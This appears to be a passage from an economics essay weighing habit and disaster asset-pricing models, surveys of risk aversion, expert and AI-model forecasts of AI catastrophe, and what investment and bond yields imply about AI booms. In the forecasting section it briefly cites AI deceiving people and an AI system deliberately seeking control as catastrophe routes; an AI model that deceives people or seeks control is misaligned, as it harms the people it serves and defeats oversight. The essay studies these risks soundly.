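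For a sudden fall of 15 percent, a multiple of around four is much easier to reconcile with share prices than one in the hundreds. Standard utility would need a γ of about 9 to produce a multiple of four. But share prices restrict only the combination of how likely a disaster is and how highly investors value a dollar when it happens. Investors who put the chance at 0.2 percent a year instead of 2 percent could value that dollar several times more highly and still demand the same premium.

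## Does risk aversion really rise in bad times?

Share prices depend on the chance of a disaster multiplied by how much people value a dollar during one, so it is hard to tell higher risk aversion from higher risk using prices alone. If insurance against a disaster doubles in price, the disaster may have become twice as likely, or people may value a dollar during it twice as much as before.

Recessions don't separate the two explanations, because consumption is then close to habit and the danger of something worse may also be higher.

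Evidence from outside the stock market can better separate a change in risk aversion from a change in risk. If people become more risk averse, they should turn down bets they used to accept, even when they know the odds and the odds have not changed. If the risk of an economic disaster changes instead, an estimate of that risk that doesn't use asset prices should help forecast returns.

### Households whose wealth changes

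A household with a consumption habit needs enough safe savings to pay for that habit whatever happens to the stock market. Suppose it has $200,000, keeps $100,000 safe for this purpose and puts the rest in stocks. If its savings grow by 10 percent while its habit stays the same, it can hold $120,000 in stocks, which raises the portion of its savings in stocks from 50 to 54.5 percent. With constant risk aversion, that portion would stay close to 50 percent.

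Brunnermeier and Nagel (2006), in *Do Wealth Fluctuations Generate Time-Varying Risk Aversion?*, tested this prediction on American families in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey. Their sample was families that owned shares at both ends of an interval, with 1,234 observations over five-year intervals from 1984 to 1999 and 1,455 over two-year intervals from 1999 to 2003. In the earlier sample, a 10 percent rise in savings lowered the portion in shares from 50 to 49.87 percent. In the later sample, the portion rose by a tiny amount, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Because families may misreport their savings, Brunnermeier and Nagel also estimated the effect from changes in income and inheritances, which families report separately, and still found no sign of habit.

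Brunnermeier and Nagel found a great deal of inertia. Most of the change in a typical family's portfolio would have happened even if the family had not traded. Slow trading could hide a change in risk aversion, so they looked for a delayed response over the following interval. Their largest estimate was a rise from 50 to 50.4 percent. Families responded no more clearly to large changes in wealth than to small ones.

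*Wealth Fluctuations and Risk Preferences* (Meeuwis, 2020) uses much more data, covering the portfolios and incomes of millions of American retirement savers from 2006 to 2018. Future earnings are a kind of wealth, and if risk aversion is constant, only their ratio to savings affects how people invest. Equal percentage rises in income and savings should therefore have equal and opposite effects. In the data, income had the larger effect, which suggests that people become less risk-averse as they get richer. Meeuwis estimates that a permanent 10 percent rise in income lowers risk aversion by 1.7 percent.

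Habit predicts an effect in this direction, but a far larger one. Under Campbell and Cochrane's formula, if one person's consumption rises by 10 percent from the steady state while habit stays fixed, effective risk aversion falls from 35 to 14, a drop of 60 percent.

Other studies that Meeuwis reviews have conflicting results. Pierre-André Chiappori and Monica Paiella found no effect of wealth on risk-taking in Italian data. Laurent Calvet and Paolo Sodini compared Swedish twins and found that the richer twin held a considerably larger share of savings in risky assets. Another group of researchers found that investors became more risk-averse after their homes lost value.

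Choi, Jeon and Koo (2018), in *Duesenberry's Theory of Consumption*, offer a possible reason for the disagreement. In their model, changing consumption is costly, so people keep it constant until their wealth moves outside a certain range. They invest the smallest portion of their wealth in shares when it is inside the range and the largest when it is at either end. In simulations, gains in wealth raise the portion in shares when the market is rising, but leave it unchanged or slightly lower it when the market is falling or very volatile. The model reconciles the household studies, but it gives less support to habit because people in it appear most risk-averse in quiet markets, not in slumps.

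The household evidence is a bigger problem for habit models if the habit is external, although externality is a common defence of them. An external habit does not respond to one household's own wealth, so a family that gets richer moves further above its habit than it would if the habit rose too, and its risk aversion should fall by more.

A better defence is that people may become fearful because the country is in trouble, whatever is happening to their own savings. The surplus consumption ratio, S, measures how the whole economy is doing, and Brunnermeier and Nagel's comparison between families would miss a rise in fear that all families share. They removed any change common to all families in the same region and year, because not everyone can buy shares at once and a shared change in demand mostly moves prices. This defence differs slightly from Campbell and Cochrane's formula, in which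 people compare their own consumption with habit, but it is reasonable, and surveys of the same people before and after a crisis can test it.

### Bank clients before and after 2008

In the summer of 2007, a large Italian bank surveyed 1,686 clients who had at least 10,000 euros at the bank. Two years later, after the stock market crash, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2017), in *Time Varying Risk Aversion*, asked 666 of them some of the same questions. The proportion who wanted "low return and no risk" from their investments had risen from 16 to 43 percent.

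That answer could simply reflect pessimism about shares, so the survey also included a bet with fixed odds. Clients imagined a room with two doors, one hiding 10,000 euros and the other nothing. They could open one door, or leave by a service door with a guaranteed sum. The bet is worth 5,000 euros on average. To avoid the risk, the average client would give up 973 euros of this in 2007 and 2,215 euros in 2009. The median rose from 1,000 to 3,500 euros.

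The clients' trading was roughly consistent with their answers. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, clients whose answers to the first question had become more cautious sold, on net, an average of 5.2 percent of their risky assets per month, compared with 2.1 percent for the others. This difference is only weakly significant.

Models with constant risk aversion do not predict such a large change in people's attitude to a bet with known odds. Government employees and pensioners became at least as cautious as everyone else, so job insecurity, which might reasonably make people avoid other risks, does not seem to explain the change. Habit also has trouble explaining it. The 295 clients who had lost nothing on their investments had little obvious reason to cut their consumption towards their habit, yet the amount they would give up to avoid the bet rose from 649 to 2,260 euros.

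Guiso and colleagues suspect that fear caused the rise in risk aversion. In their experiment, students who had watched five minutes of a gruesome horror film would give up 27 percent more than other students to avoid a similar bet. The whole effect came from students who disliked horror films.

They also calculate that doubling risk aversion for one year could roughly halve share prices, enough to account for the crash, but this estimate is far too large. If the premium that investors require for holding shares rises from 6 to 12 percent for only one year, share prices should fall by about 5 percent. If the increase fades with the five-year half-life in Campbell and Cochrane's model, the fall is closer to 30 percent. Higher risk aversion can therefore explain a crash only if it lasts for years, and two surveys aren't enough to measure how long it lasted.

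Martin Weber and colleagues got a different result from customers of an English online broker, whom they surveyed repeatedly between September 2008 and June 2009. The customers chose to take less risk as the crisis went on, but their stated attitudes to risk did not change. Guiso and colleagues point out that the crisis was already under way at the time of the first survey, so the customers may have become more cautious before they were first surveyed. That is plausible, but it leaves the Italian clients as the main direct evidence that risk aversion rose in 2008. This evidence supports the claim that people become more afraid in bad times, but not the claim that they do so because their consumption has moved closer to habit.

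### Finance professionals shown a boom or a bust

An experiment can hold wealth, income and odds constant, which no survey of a real crisis can do. In *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion*, Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues (2015) recruited finance professionals at a financial trade fair. They showed half of them a chart of a booming stock market and the other half a chart of a crashing one, and asked how they would invest in such a market. Each professional then decided how much of 200 Swiss francs to put into a risky asset that had an even chance of paying two and a half times the stake or nothing.

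The professionals who had been thinking about a boom invested 58 percent of the money on average, while those who had been thinking about a crash invested 45 percent. In a second task, where they did not know the odds, the crash group invested 17 percent less than the boom group, although both groups had similar expectations of success. The crash group also reported more fear. In a separate experiment, people took less risk when they expected painful electric shocks than when they expected mild ones.

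Other researchers have not reproduced the effect of the charts. Koenig-Kersting and Trautmann, in *Countercyclical risk aversion*, repeated the experiment with students and found no difference in how much they invested. Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *On the priming of risk preferences*, ran four online experiments with 1,939 people. The first closely followed the original, and the other three used different prompts to produce stronger emotions. None of the prompts significantly affected risk-taking, even when they changed people's emotions. People in a better mood took more risk, but fear did not explain their choices.

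Alempaki and colleagues calculate that 246 people would be enough for a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, so their null result is unlikely to be due to chance. The original result could be a false positive or an overestimate, or it may be that only professionals react this way. The online participants also played for much less money than the professionals did, at most about $5 in the first experiment. Even so, the experiment with professionals is weak evidence that risk aversion rises in a crash.

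The experiment would be an odd test of habit even if it had replicated. Showing people a chart does not change their consumption, so under Campbell and Cochrane's formula it should not change their risk aversion.

### Crises, recessions and wars

Tyler Muir's *Financial Crises and Risk Premia* (2017) compares financial crises, other recessions and wars in 14 countries over more than 140 years. Risk premia rose a great deal only in the financial crises. Consumption, however, fell about as much in financial crises as in other recessions, and fell most in wars.

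If falling consumption drives risk aversion, the premium should have risen most in wars. The simplest disaster models have the same problem, because investors in them fear war most, and the danger of further losses is high once a war has begun. Wartime prices are a poor test because governments often restricted trading and rationed goods, but these controls do not explain why the premium differs between financial crises and ordinary recessions. Muir's results fit better with theories in which the premium depends on the health of banks and other financial firms. When these firms lose capital, they can bear less risk, and the premium rises even if the typical household is no more averse to risk.

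Risk aversion may also change for reasons unrelated to consumption. Bekaert, Engstrom and Grenadier (2010), in *Stock and bond returns with Moody Investors*, added random changes in mood to a habit model. One parameter sets the correlation between surprises in consumption and surprises in risk aversion. At −1, the model closely resembles Campbell and Cochrane's, and mood matters more as the correlation approaches zero. The model matches the average premium and the volatility of returns on both shares and long-term bonds, although it makes the two move together too closely. But it also assumes that consumption is more uncertain whenever people are more risk-averse, so we cannot tell from the model which of the two is responsible for these results.

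Geert Bekaert, Eric Engstrom and Nancy Xu later tried to separate them in *The Time Variation in Risk Appetite and Uncertainty* (2022), which estimates daily indexes of risk aversion and economic uncertainty. The gap between the volatility implied by share options and the volatility investors should expect is very informative about risk aversion. Corporate bond yields and volatility are more closely related to uncertainty. Both indexes vary over time, which favours a combination of habit and disaster models. But the split depends on the model used. Seo and Wachter, for example, explained similar option prices with a changing chance of disaster and constant risk aversion.

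Estimating the probability of a disaster from consumption data alone avoids this circularity. Huang, Jin and Zhou did this in *Real(istic) Time-Varying Probability of Consumption Disasters* (2025), using records from 42 countries, some going back to 1833. When their estimated probability is high, shares tend to earn more than safe assets over the following years. This holds over time, between countries, and for returns they did not use to make the forecast. Their model needs a γ of 5.2 to match average returns.

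This is the best recent evidence for disaster models, but it doesn't count against habit models. An estimate of disaster risk based on consumption tends to rise after consumption falls, which is also when S is low. A fair test would include both measures in the same forecast and check which one still improves it.

Measures based on prices and on consumption diverged widely in the 2008 crisis. Huang and colleagues find signs of worldwide disasters in the two world wars and the Great Depression, but not in the recession of 2007 to 2009. Yet Robert Barro and Gordon Liao's estimate of the chance of disaster, based on option prices, reached 42 percent in 2008. Investors may have seen a real danger that governments and central banks then averted, or they may have become much more afraid of an ordinary one. The Italian survey suggests that increased fear was at least part of the reason for the high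 estimate.

In a 2016 survey of Americans by James Choi and Adriana Robertson, 45 percent said concern about economic disasters was a very or extremely important factor in how much they invest in shares. This makes it more plausible that disasters affect share prices, but people whose consumption was close to their habit would worry about disasters too. The survey was also done only once, so it cannot show whether the worry grows in bad times.

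### Is a risk aversion of 35 or 80 believable?

Even if risk aversion rises in bad times, it may start far below the level in Campbell and Cochrane's model, where it is 35 over consumption and about 80 over wealth in the steady state. Choi and colleagues report that estimates for individuals usually lie between 0.7 and 2, whereas asset-pricing models typically need 10 or more.

The higher numbers imply strange choices about a coin toss. Suppose someone consumes 100 units, has a habit of 94.3 and must absorb any gain or loss in current consumption. With γ = 2, they would refuse a toss in which they could lose 3 units, however large the prize for winning. Under standard utility with the same γ, they would refuse the toss regardless of the prize only if they could lose at least half of their consumption.

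Campbell and Cochrane object to surveys that ask about very large bets. They also cite Shmuel Kandel and Robert Stambaugh, who showed that a high risk aversion can look absurd or reasonable depending on the size of the bet.

The surveys and experiments described above support this point, although the bets were fairly small. The next table converts the average answers into a level of constant relative risk aversion. The middle column shows the level if people consider the bet on its own, and the last column shows it if they add the bet to 200,000 euros or francs of other wealth.

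| People and situation | Bet on its own | Bet added to wealth of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Italian bank clients, 2007 | 0.24 | 16 |
| Italian bank clients, 2009 | 0.46 | 42 |
| Finance professionals, boom | 0.27 | 280 |
| Finance professionals, crash | 0.36 | 360 |

The same answers can therefore imply a risk aversion far below 1 or well above 80. Such bets can show whether people have become more cautious, but they are a very poor measure of how cautious people are.

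This makes the low estimates less reliable but doesn't make the high ones believable. In Campbell and Cochrane's model, one person's loss doesn't change habit, so no prize could compensate someone at the steady state for even a tiny chance of losing 5.7 percent of consumption. People who change careers or start businesses routinely risk losing more than that. Finding low risk aversion in surveys about large bets would contradict the model more directly than finding it in surveys about small bets.

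Consumption commitments, such as a mortgage or a long lease, may explain the pattern better. Brunnermeier and Nagel note that regular mortgage payments affect a household's investments much as a habit does. After a moderate loss, a family keeps paying for its house and has to cut everything else sharply, so it strongly fears such losses. After a large enough loss, it moves somewhere cheaper and can spread the cuts more evenly. Raj Chetty and Adam Szeidl have shown that commitments therefore make people much more averse to moderate risks than to large ones. If something like this explains the high risk aversion implied by share prices, a figure of 35 would greatly exaggerate how much people dislike a collapse.

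Campbell and Cochrane's other defence was that no rival model with mildly risk-averse people fits the data over both short and long periods. In George Constantinides's habit model, for example, people are only mildly averse to bets on their wealth because they adjust their consumption slowly after a gain or loss. The model matches the smoothness of consumption from one year to the next. But because people do adjust eventually, it implies that consumption over long periods is as volatile as share returns, while actual consumption is much smoother. Campbell and Cochrane's claim, however, covers only models in which everyone is identical.

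Because people differ, the "representative agent" in such a model need not resemble any of them. Campbell and Cochrane give an example from Constantinides and Darrell Duffie, in which everybody has standard utility and low risk aversion but cannot insure against losing their own income. In a recession, average consumption may fall by only 2 percent because most people lose nothing and a few lose a great deal. Shares that do badly in recessions are therefore unattractive even to people who are only mildly risk-averse. An economist who looked only at average consumption would conclude that people were extremely risk-averse and became more so in recessions.

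Household data provide some support for this explanation. Meeuwis could match how savers invest only by assuming that large, lasting income losses are more common in recessions, although the match also required risk aversion to fall somewhat with wealth.

If the argument is right, most of the evidence on individuals does not count against the habit model, but the model means something different. If S stands for the risk that a few people will lose most of their income, then individuals face more danger in a recession, and 35 does not measure how much anyone dislikes a loss. The model could still price shares correctly, but its effective risk aversion would be the wrong figure for deciding how much risk of collapse to accept. That decision would require people's own, lower risk aversion and an estimate of how unequally a collapse would spread its losses.

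## How likely and how large are AI booms and AI disasters?

Whether faster growth is worth a risk of collapse depends on how likely the collapse is, how far consumption would fall and how much people stand to gain. Economic history gives some idea of how far consumption could fall. Forecasts are almost the only evidence on how likely AI is to cause a collapse, and most of them measure deaths or dollars of damage instead of lost consumption. Estimates of the gain are based partly on technology companies' investment, and share and bond prices offer a rough check on what investors expect.

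### Catastrophes that lower consumption

War has done the most damage in the past. Barro and Ursúa's averages imply that consumption fell by about a third in wartime disasters, compared with 17 percent in other disasters. Wars also kill people and destroy factories and housing, which take years to rebuild.

An engineered pandemic could kill far more people than a war and still do less lasting harm to survivors' consumption, because it leaves buildings and machines intact. Under the common assumption that labour earns two-thirds of output and capital one-third, losing a tenth of all workers lowers total output by about 7 percent but raises output per survivor by almost 4 percent. Consumption would still fall while people were ill or avoided each other, and it could fall a long way if essential services stopped. Consumption per person would badly understate the harm because it leaves out the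 dead.

Infrastructure failures can cut consumption deeply but briefly. If a cyberattack on power and payment systems halved consumption for a month, consumption for the year would fall by only about 4 percent. The outage would have to last nearly two and a half months to cause the 10 percent fall that counts as a consumption disaster. Recovery could be quick if the equipment still worked, though a long blackout would also kill people.

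The Great Depression shows that a financial crash can lower consumption by a fifth for years, even though it kills few people directly. A crash in AI investment would be a consumption disaster only if it spread to the rest of the economy. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the 2027 capital spending of the five largest American AI infrastructure companies at $1.09 trillion, or 3.4 percent of American GDP. Stopping all of that spending would directly reduce investment rather than consumption. Consumption would fall by 10 percent or more only if banks failed or households cut back sharply as their savings lost value.

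### Forecasts of catastrophe

Many alarming forecasts concern events much smaller than these. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carry on as usual. They put the chance at 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people.

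However, harm could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, which is about 0.3 percent of annual US GDP. The experts could also count civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. The 24 risks also overlap, so their probabilities can't be added up.

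The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) separates small catastrophes from very large ones. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70 percent and the public 35 percent. The forecasters thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

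The institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. It described a slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by 2030.

In September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) added forecasts by four leading AI models. One of the models had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July, though nobody can yet check its forecasts for 2050. The table compares the median forecasts for a catastrophe of this size.

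| Forecasters and scenario | By 2030 (%) | By 2050 (%) | By 2100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow AI progress | 0.08 | 1 | 2 |
| Experts, rapid AI progress | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Experts, no scenario given | 0.3 | 2 | 5 |
| Four AI models, no scenario given | 0.47 | 6 | 12.3 |

The AI models disagreed considerably, with forecasts for 2050 ranging from 1.5 to 7.5 percent.

A 5 percent chance by 2050 is equivalent to about 0.2 percent a year, well below Barro and Ursúa's figure of 3.6 percent a year for an ordinary consumption disaster in a single country. But the threshold for a catastrophe of this kind is extremely high. The Second World War killed about 3 percent of the world's population and would not have reached it, although many of the worst falls in consumption on record happened during that war. The table therefore leaves out most of the collapses that asset-pricing models consider,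 though it does include extinction.

Forecasts for smaller events do not fill the gap. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median forecast of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity was a 0.3 percent chance per year of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. This rose to 1.5 percent if AI reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The increase is fivefold, the same as between slow and rapid progress in the experts' forecasts for 2050. But an epidemic of 100,000 deaths need not visibly affect world consumption.

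None of these surveys asked how likely AI is to cut consumption by, say, 20 percent. Under rapid progress, the probability by 2050 could easily be above 5 percent, because many possible collapses would kill fewer than one person in ten. It should be well below 62 percent, because most events that cause $100 billion of damage would hardly affect total consumption. Only the added risk matters for a decision about speeding up AI. For the deadliest catastrophes, the experts' forecasts imply an added risk of about 4 percentage points by 2050, assuming that the slow and rapid scenarios differ only in how fast AI progresses.

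### Forecasts of extinction

Individual researchers often give much higher probabilities, and for a worse outcome. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a senior AI safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 percent, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). A catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity must be at least as likely as one that kills everyone, so Hubinger is far more worried than the median expert in the institute's survey.

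Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up one number for a question that depends on so many things. Estimates vary widely. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and experts chosen for their opposing views discussed the question. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Forecasters in an earlier tournament, which Saeri and colleagues cite, put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3 percent.

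A single figure for "doom" is of little use here, even if it is accurate, because a 3 percent chance of extinction could go with almost any chance of a collapse that people survive. The relative likelihood of the two depends on how AI does harm. A financial crash or power grid failure is very unlikely to kill everyone, while an AI system that deliberately seeks control might leave no possible outcome between no disaster and extinction.

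### How large a boom does investment imply?

Jessica Wachter, who built the model with a changing chance of disaster, and Jonathan Wachter estimate the gain from AI by working out how productive it must be to justify companies' spending. Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else, and rare booms raise productivity only in the AI sector.

A company buys equipment until the last dollar it spends earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return its investors require. If equipment suddenly becomes 2.7 times as productive, the company will want 2.7 times as much of it. We can therefore infer the size of the boom from the growth of the capital stock, if companies are right about what their equipment will earn.

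The five largest companies invested $155 billion in 2022. At a depreciation rate of 25 percent a year, this implies that they had about $620 billion of capital. Their investment from 2024 to 2027, including forecasts, adds up to $2,452 billion. It has to pay for the growth in capital, one year's depreciation on the old stock and three years' depreciation on the new one. This gives

size of boom = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

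The boom multiplies productivity in the AI sector, which was only about 3 percent of the economy, so it raises GDP by about 5 percent. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. The table shows the three possible outcomes. The fourth column subtracts the extra AI investment, which people cannot consume, and the last column shows the rise in the equity premium when γ is 3.

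| Further booms by 2030 | Chance (%) | Rise in GDP (%) | Rise after extra AI investment (% of initial GDP) | AI share of output (%) | Rise in equity premium (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 0.03 |
| One | 50 | 20 | 16 | 19 | 0.16 |
| Two | 25 | 58 | 47 | 39 | 0.61 |

The average rise in GDP is about 26 percent. With two further booms, AI adds almost 7 percent a year to growth between 2024 and 2030. That is less than the 10 percent a year in Jones's example and slower than Japan's growth after the Second World War, when income per person rose tenfold in 25 years.

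After 2030, the chance of a boom is 4 percent a year. By 2050, AI raises GDP by an average of 30 percent if no boom came in 2029 or 2030, and by 231 percent if two booms came in those years. In the middle 80 percent of simulations, the increase ranges from 5 to 58 percent in the first case and from 58 to 440 percent in the second.

The estimate of 2.7 is the most reliable of these numbers, but it depends on the companies being right. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the investment could be a bubble, like the investment in fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s. Companies may also be spending too much in total because each hopes to win the same customers. When Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company separately, the implied boom ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

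Much less evidence supports the later booms. Wachter and Wachter chose 50 percent because it represents the greatest uncertainty, and they cite a median forecast on the website Metaculus that general AI will arrive around 2028. But experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* give an 80 percent chance that AI able to do most non-physical work at a reasonable cost will exist before 2100, and if it does, their median date is 2050. A productivity boom may not require AI that general, but the experts' forecasts make two further booms by 2030 look optimistic.

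The 4 percent figure comes from share prices. With a dividend yield of about 1 percent and a required real return of 8 percent, American share prices imply dividend growth of about 7 percent a year. Wachter and Wachter set the chance of a boom so that the AI sector grows at this rate. But 7 percent is the growth rate for the whole market, and in their model the whole economy grows that fast only once AI makes up nearly all of it.

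### Why booms raise the equity premium

The chance of a boom makes shares riskier, even though it is a chance of good news. Shares then pay best when people are already rich, so investors will not pay the full average value of the gain. If consumption rises by a share a with a yearly chance p, the premium is approximately

boom premium = p × a × [1 − (1 + a)^(−γ)]

Wachter and Wachter use a γ of 3 and recursive preferences with an elasticity of 1, the same values as in Wachter's disaster model. They report that in an economy consisting entirely of AI, where each boom raises consumption by 93 percent, AI raises the equity premium by about 3 percentage points and the safe interest rate by about half a point. At the AI shares in the table, the premium rises by at most 0.6 points, so investors today need not be demanding anything close to an extra 3 points.

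Even the limit is weak evidence of how much people dislike a collapse. A 4 percent yearly chance of a 93 percent rise adds about 3 points to the premium when γ is 3. The same chance of a 48 percent fall, which would undo that rise, would add about 12 points. This is because the value of an extra dollar can fall only to zero in a boom but can rise without limit in a disaster. Prices that mainly reflect hopes of a boom therefore depend little on the part of the utility curve that matters for a collapse. The model also leaves out habit, so people in it enjoy a boom just as much after getting used to it.

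### A boom that makes most investors poorer

Wachter and Wachter assume everyone shares in the boom. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, considers a boom that makes the typical investor poorer. In the main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the investor's share of it, so the investor consumes 25 percent less. The gains go to founders and other owners of private AI companies, in which the investor cannot buy stock.

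Publicly traded AI shares are then a form of insurance. In the example, their dividends more than triple in the boom, while other shares' dividends rise by a fifth. With γ = 4, a dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as before the boom, so the household will pay a high price for AI shares in advance. If the boom has a 1 percent chance each year, investors pay $26.50 for each dollar of dividends from AI shares and $13.30 for each dollar from other shares. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the two prices are almost the same.

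Extinction risk makes this insurance less valuable because nobody would be alive to collect. With a 1 percent yearly chance of these advances in AI, the price of AI shares drops to $20.50 per dollar of dividends if a fifth of the advances lead to extinction.

In another example, a household with γ = 10 would give up 1 percent of its consumption forever to stop AI development, even though a good outcome is more than twice as likely as a bad one. It would accept development if it could buy a stake in the private companies. Government transfers could also help, because in a vastly richer economy, even transfers funded by a wasteful tax could leave the household better off than before.

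An AI system generated the paper's model, calculations and text. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification, the tests and a preface that lists the paper's faults. One is that the general proposition behind the example of stopping AI is wrong as written, because it should have excluded extinction risk. The example gives extinction a utility of zero, which at γ = 10 is higher than the utility of being alive at any level of consumption. The basic idea of insurance doesn't depend on this mistake, but there is little evidence for it. AI-heavy share indexes have outperformed the wider market, but they would also have done so if investors simply expected higher profits.

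As in Constantinides and Duffie's example, average consumption would be misleading. National statistics would show a 50 percent boom, while a typical household's consumption fell slightly more than in the average consumption disaster in Barro and Ursúa's data.

### Extinction and collapse push interest rates in opposite directions

Share prices reflect both hopes of profit and fears of disaster. A safe bond makes a fixed payment, so its price depends only on how much people expect to value that payment. Bond prices could therefore show, in principle, whether investors fear extinction or collapse.

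A bond is worthless after extinction because nobody is left to spend the money. A greater chance of extinction makes people less willing to save, which raises interest rates. Faster expected growth also raises them. The risk of a collapse that people survive lowers interest rates if bonds still pay, as in Barro's calibration.

The next table gives the approximate size of each effect under standard utility with γ = 2.

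| Change in what investors expect | Change in the safe rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Growth is 1 point faster every year | +2 |
| 1 percent yearly chance of extinction | +1 |
| 1 percent yearly chance that consumption falls by 20 percent, bonds pay in full | −0.6 |
| 1 percent yearly chance that consumption halves, bonds pay in full | −3 |
| 1 percent yearly chance that consumption halves, bonds lose half their value | −1 |
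| 1 percent yearly chance that consumption halves, bonds lose nine-tenths | +0.6 |

The last two rows show the main weakness of this test. If a government defaults during a collapse, or inflation destroys the value of its debt, the collapse affects bonds much as extinction would. This is a realistic worry, given how badly government bills did during the Second World War.

### Bond yields when new models come out

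In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi examined yields on American government bonds before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after the releases. The fall began before the releases, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

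To check whether this could be chance, they repeated the calculation with random dates from the same years. In a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, changes this large would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds they tested. With 30 days on either side, the figure is 13 percent. The evidence for a short-term fall is therefore fairly convincing, but the evidence that it lasts is weaker. More than half of the releases came in 2025, so many of the windows overlap.

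The pattern is clearest for the 17 releases around which Metaculus forecasters moved their predicted date for general AI closer. Around the other 13, yields did not change significantly. This suggests that investors were reacting to progress in AI, though leaving out two or three particular releases can make the result statistically insignificant.

If the new models had made investors more hopeful about growth or more afraid of extinction, yields should have risen rather than fallen. Greater fear of collapse fits better, and the increase would not have to be large. According to the table, an extra 0.03 percent yearly chance that consumption halves would lower yields by 0.1 percentage points. For a 20 percent fall in consumption, the extra chance would have to be nearly 0.2 percent.

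Andrews and Farboodi do not draw this conclusion. In their simplest model, also with γ = 2, the average release either lowered expected growth by about 0.05 points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or abundance so great that money no longer matters) by about 0.1 points. In the model, greater uncertainty explains almost none of the fall, but the model assumes that the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve, so it does not account separately for a rare collapse.

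These changes are implausibly large if they last, because thirty releases would have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points in three years. A change in the chance of extreme outcomes cannot be the only cause, because such outcomes would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, yet ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-protected ones.

Other economists have explanations that involve neither slower growth nor a collapse. Maresca, for example, proposes that good news about AI shifts wealth towards people who own shares, so the people who buy safe bonds expect to be poorer even as the economy grows. Chen's idea is similar.

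Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that AI moves income from workers to owners of capital, who save more of it, and that this extra saving lowers interest rates in the long run. But rates in the model rise during the investment boom, so the model explains a fall in yields today only if investors in long-term bonds are looking well beyond the boom.

Kung and colleagues suggest that faster growth makes government debt safer. Wachter and Wachter calculate that two extra percentage points of growth a year would reduce American debt from about 120 percent of GDP to 65 percent over 30 years, and that this might lower yields by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. That is more than enough to explain the observed fall in yields. But the cost of insuring against an American default barely changed around the releases, which is some evidence against this explanation.

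Oddly, neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of Nvidia, which makes the chips for many AI models, moved much around the releases. Shares should have reacted if the releases had greatly changed investors' view of the economy. The bond data are good evidence that investors pay attention to AI but weak evidence that they fear a collapse.

The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 is even harder to interpret, because share prices can fall when investors expect lower profits without becoming more averse to risk. In Caballero's model, this happens when investors learn that they were too optimistic about returns, although the technology works and the data centres remain in use.

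## How much risk of collapse is faster growth worth?

One way to answer is to find the break-even probability, which is the chance of collapse at which people would be indifferent between taking a particular gamble on faster growth and leaving consumption as it is. If the real chance is lower, the growth is worth the risk. The break-even probability depends on how much people would gain from the growth and how badly a collapse would hurt them, so it can't be read directly from share prices or forecasts.

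### Slow growth and sudden loss

In the habit model, utility depends on consumption above habit, C − X, which is the same as S × C. If S stays constant while consumption grows, utility (apart from a constant) is

u = S^(1−γ) × C^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

This is standard utility multiplied by a constant, which does not affect any choice. People whose effective risk aversion is 35 therefore judge slow growth exactly as someone with γ = 2 and no habit would. They still benefit from higher consumption after getting used to it, because habit stays at about 94 percent of consumption, so the amount above habit doubles when consumption doubles.

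Habit adjusts to a gradual gain in consumption but not immediately to a sudden loss. Suppose consumption is 100 and habit is 94.3, a gap of 5.7 units. A gradual 1 percent gain widens the gap by only 0.057 units, because habit rises too, while a sudden 1 percent loss narrows it by a full unit. Until habit adjusts, a small sudden loss therefore counts about 17.5 times (1/S) as much as a gradual gain of the same size. Each further loss hurts more than the last, at a rate set by γ/S instead of γ.

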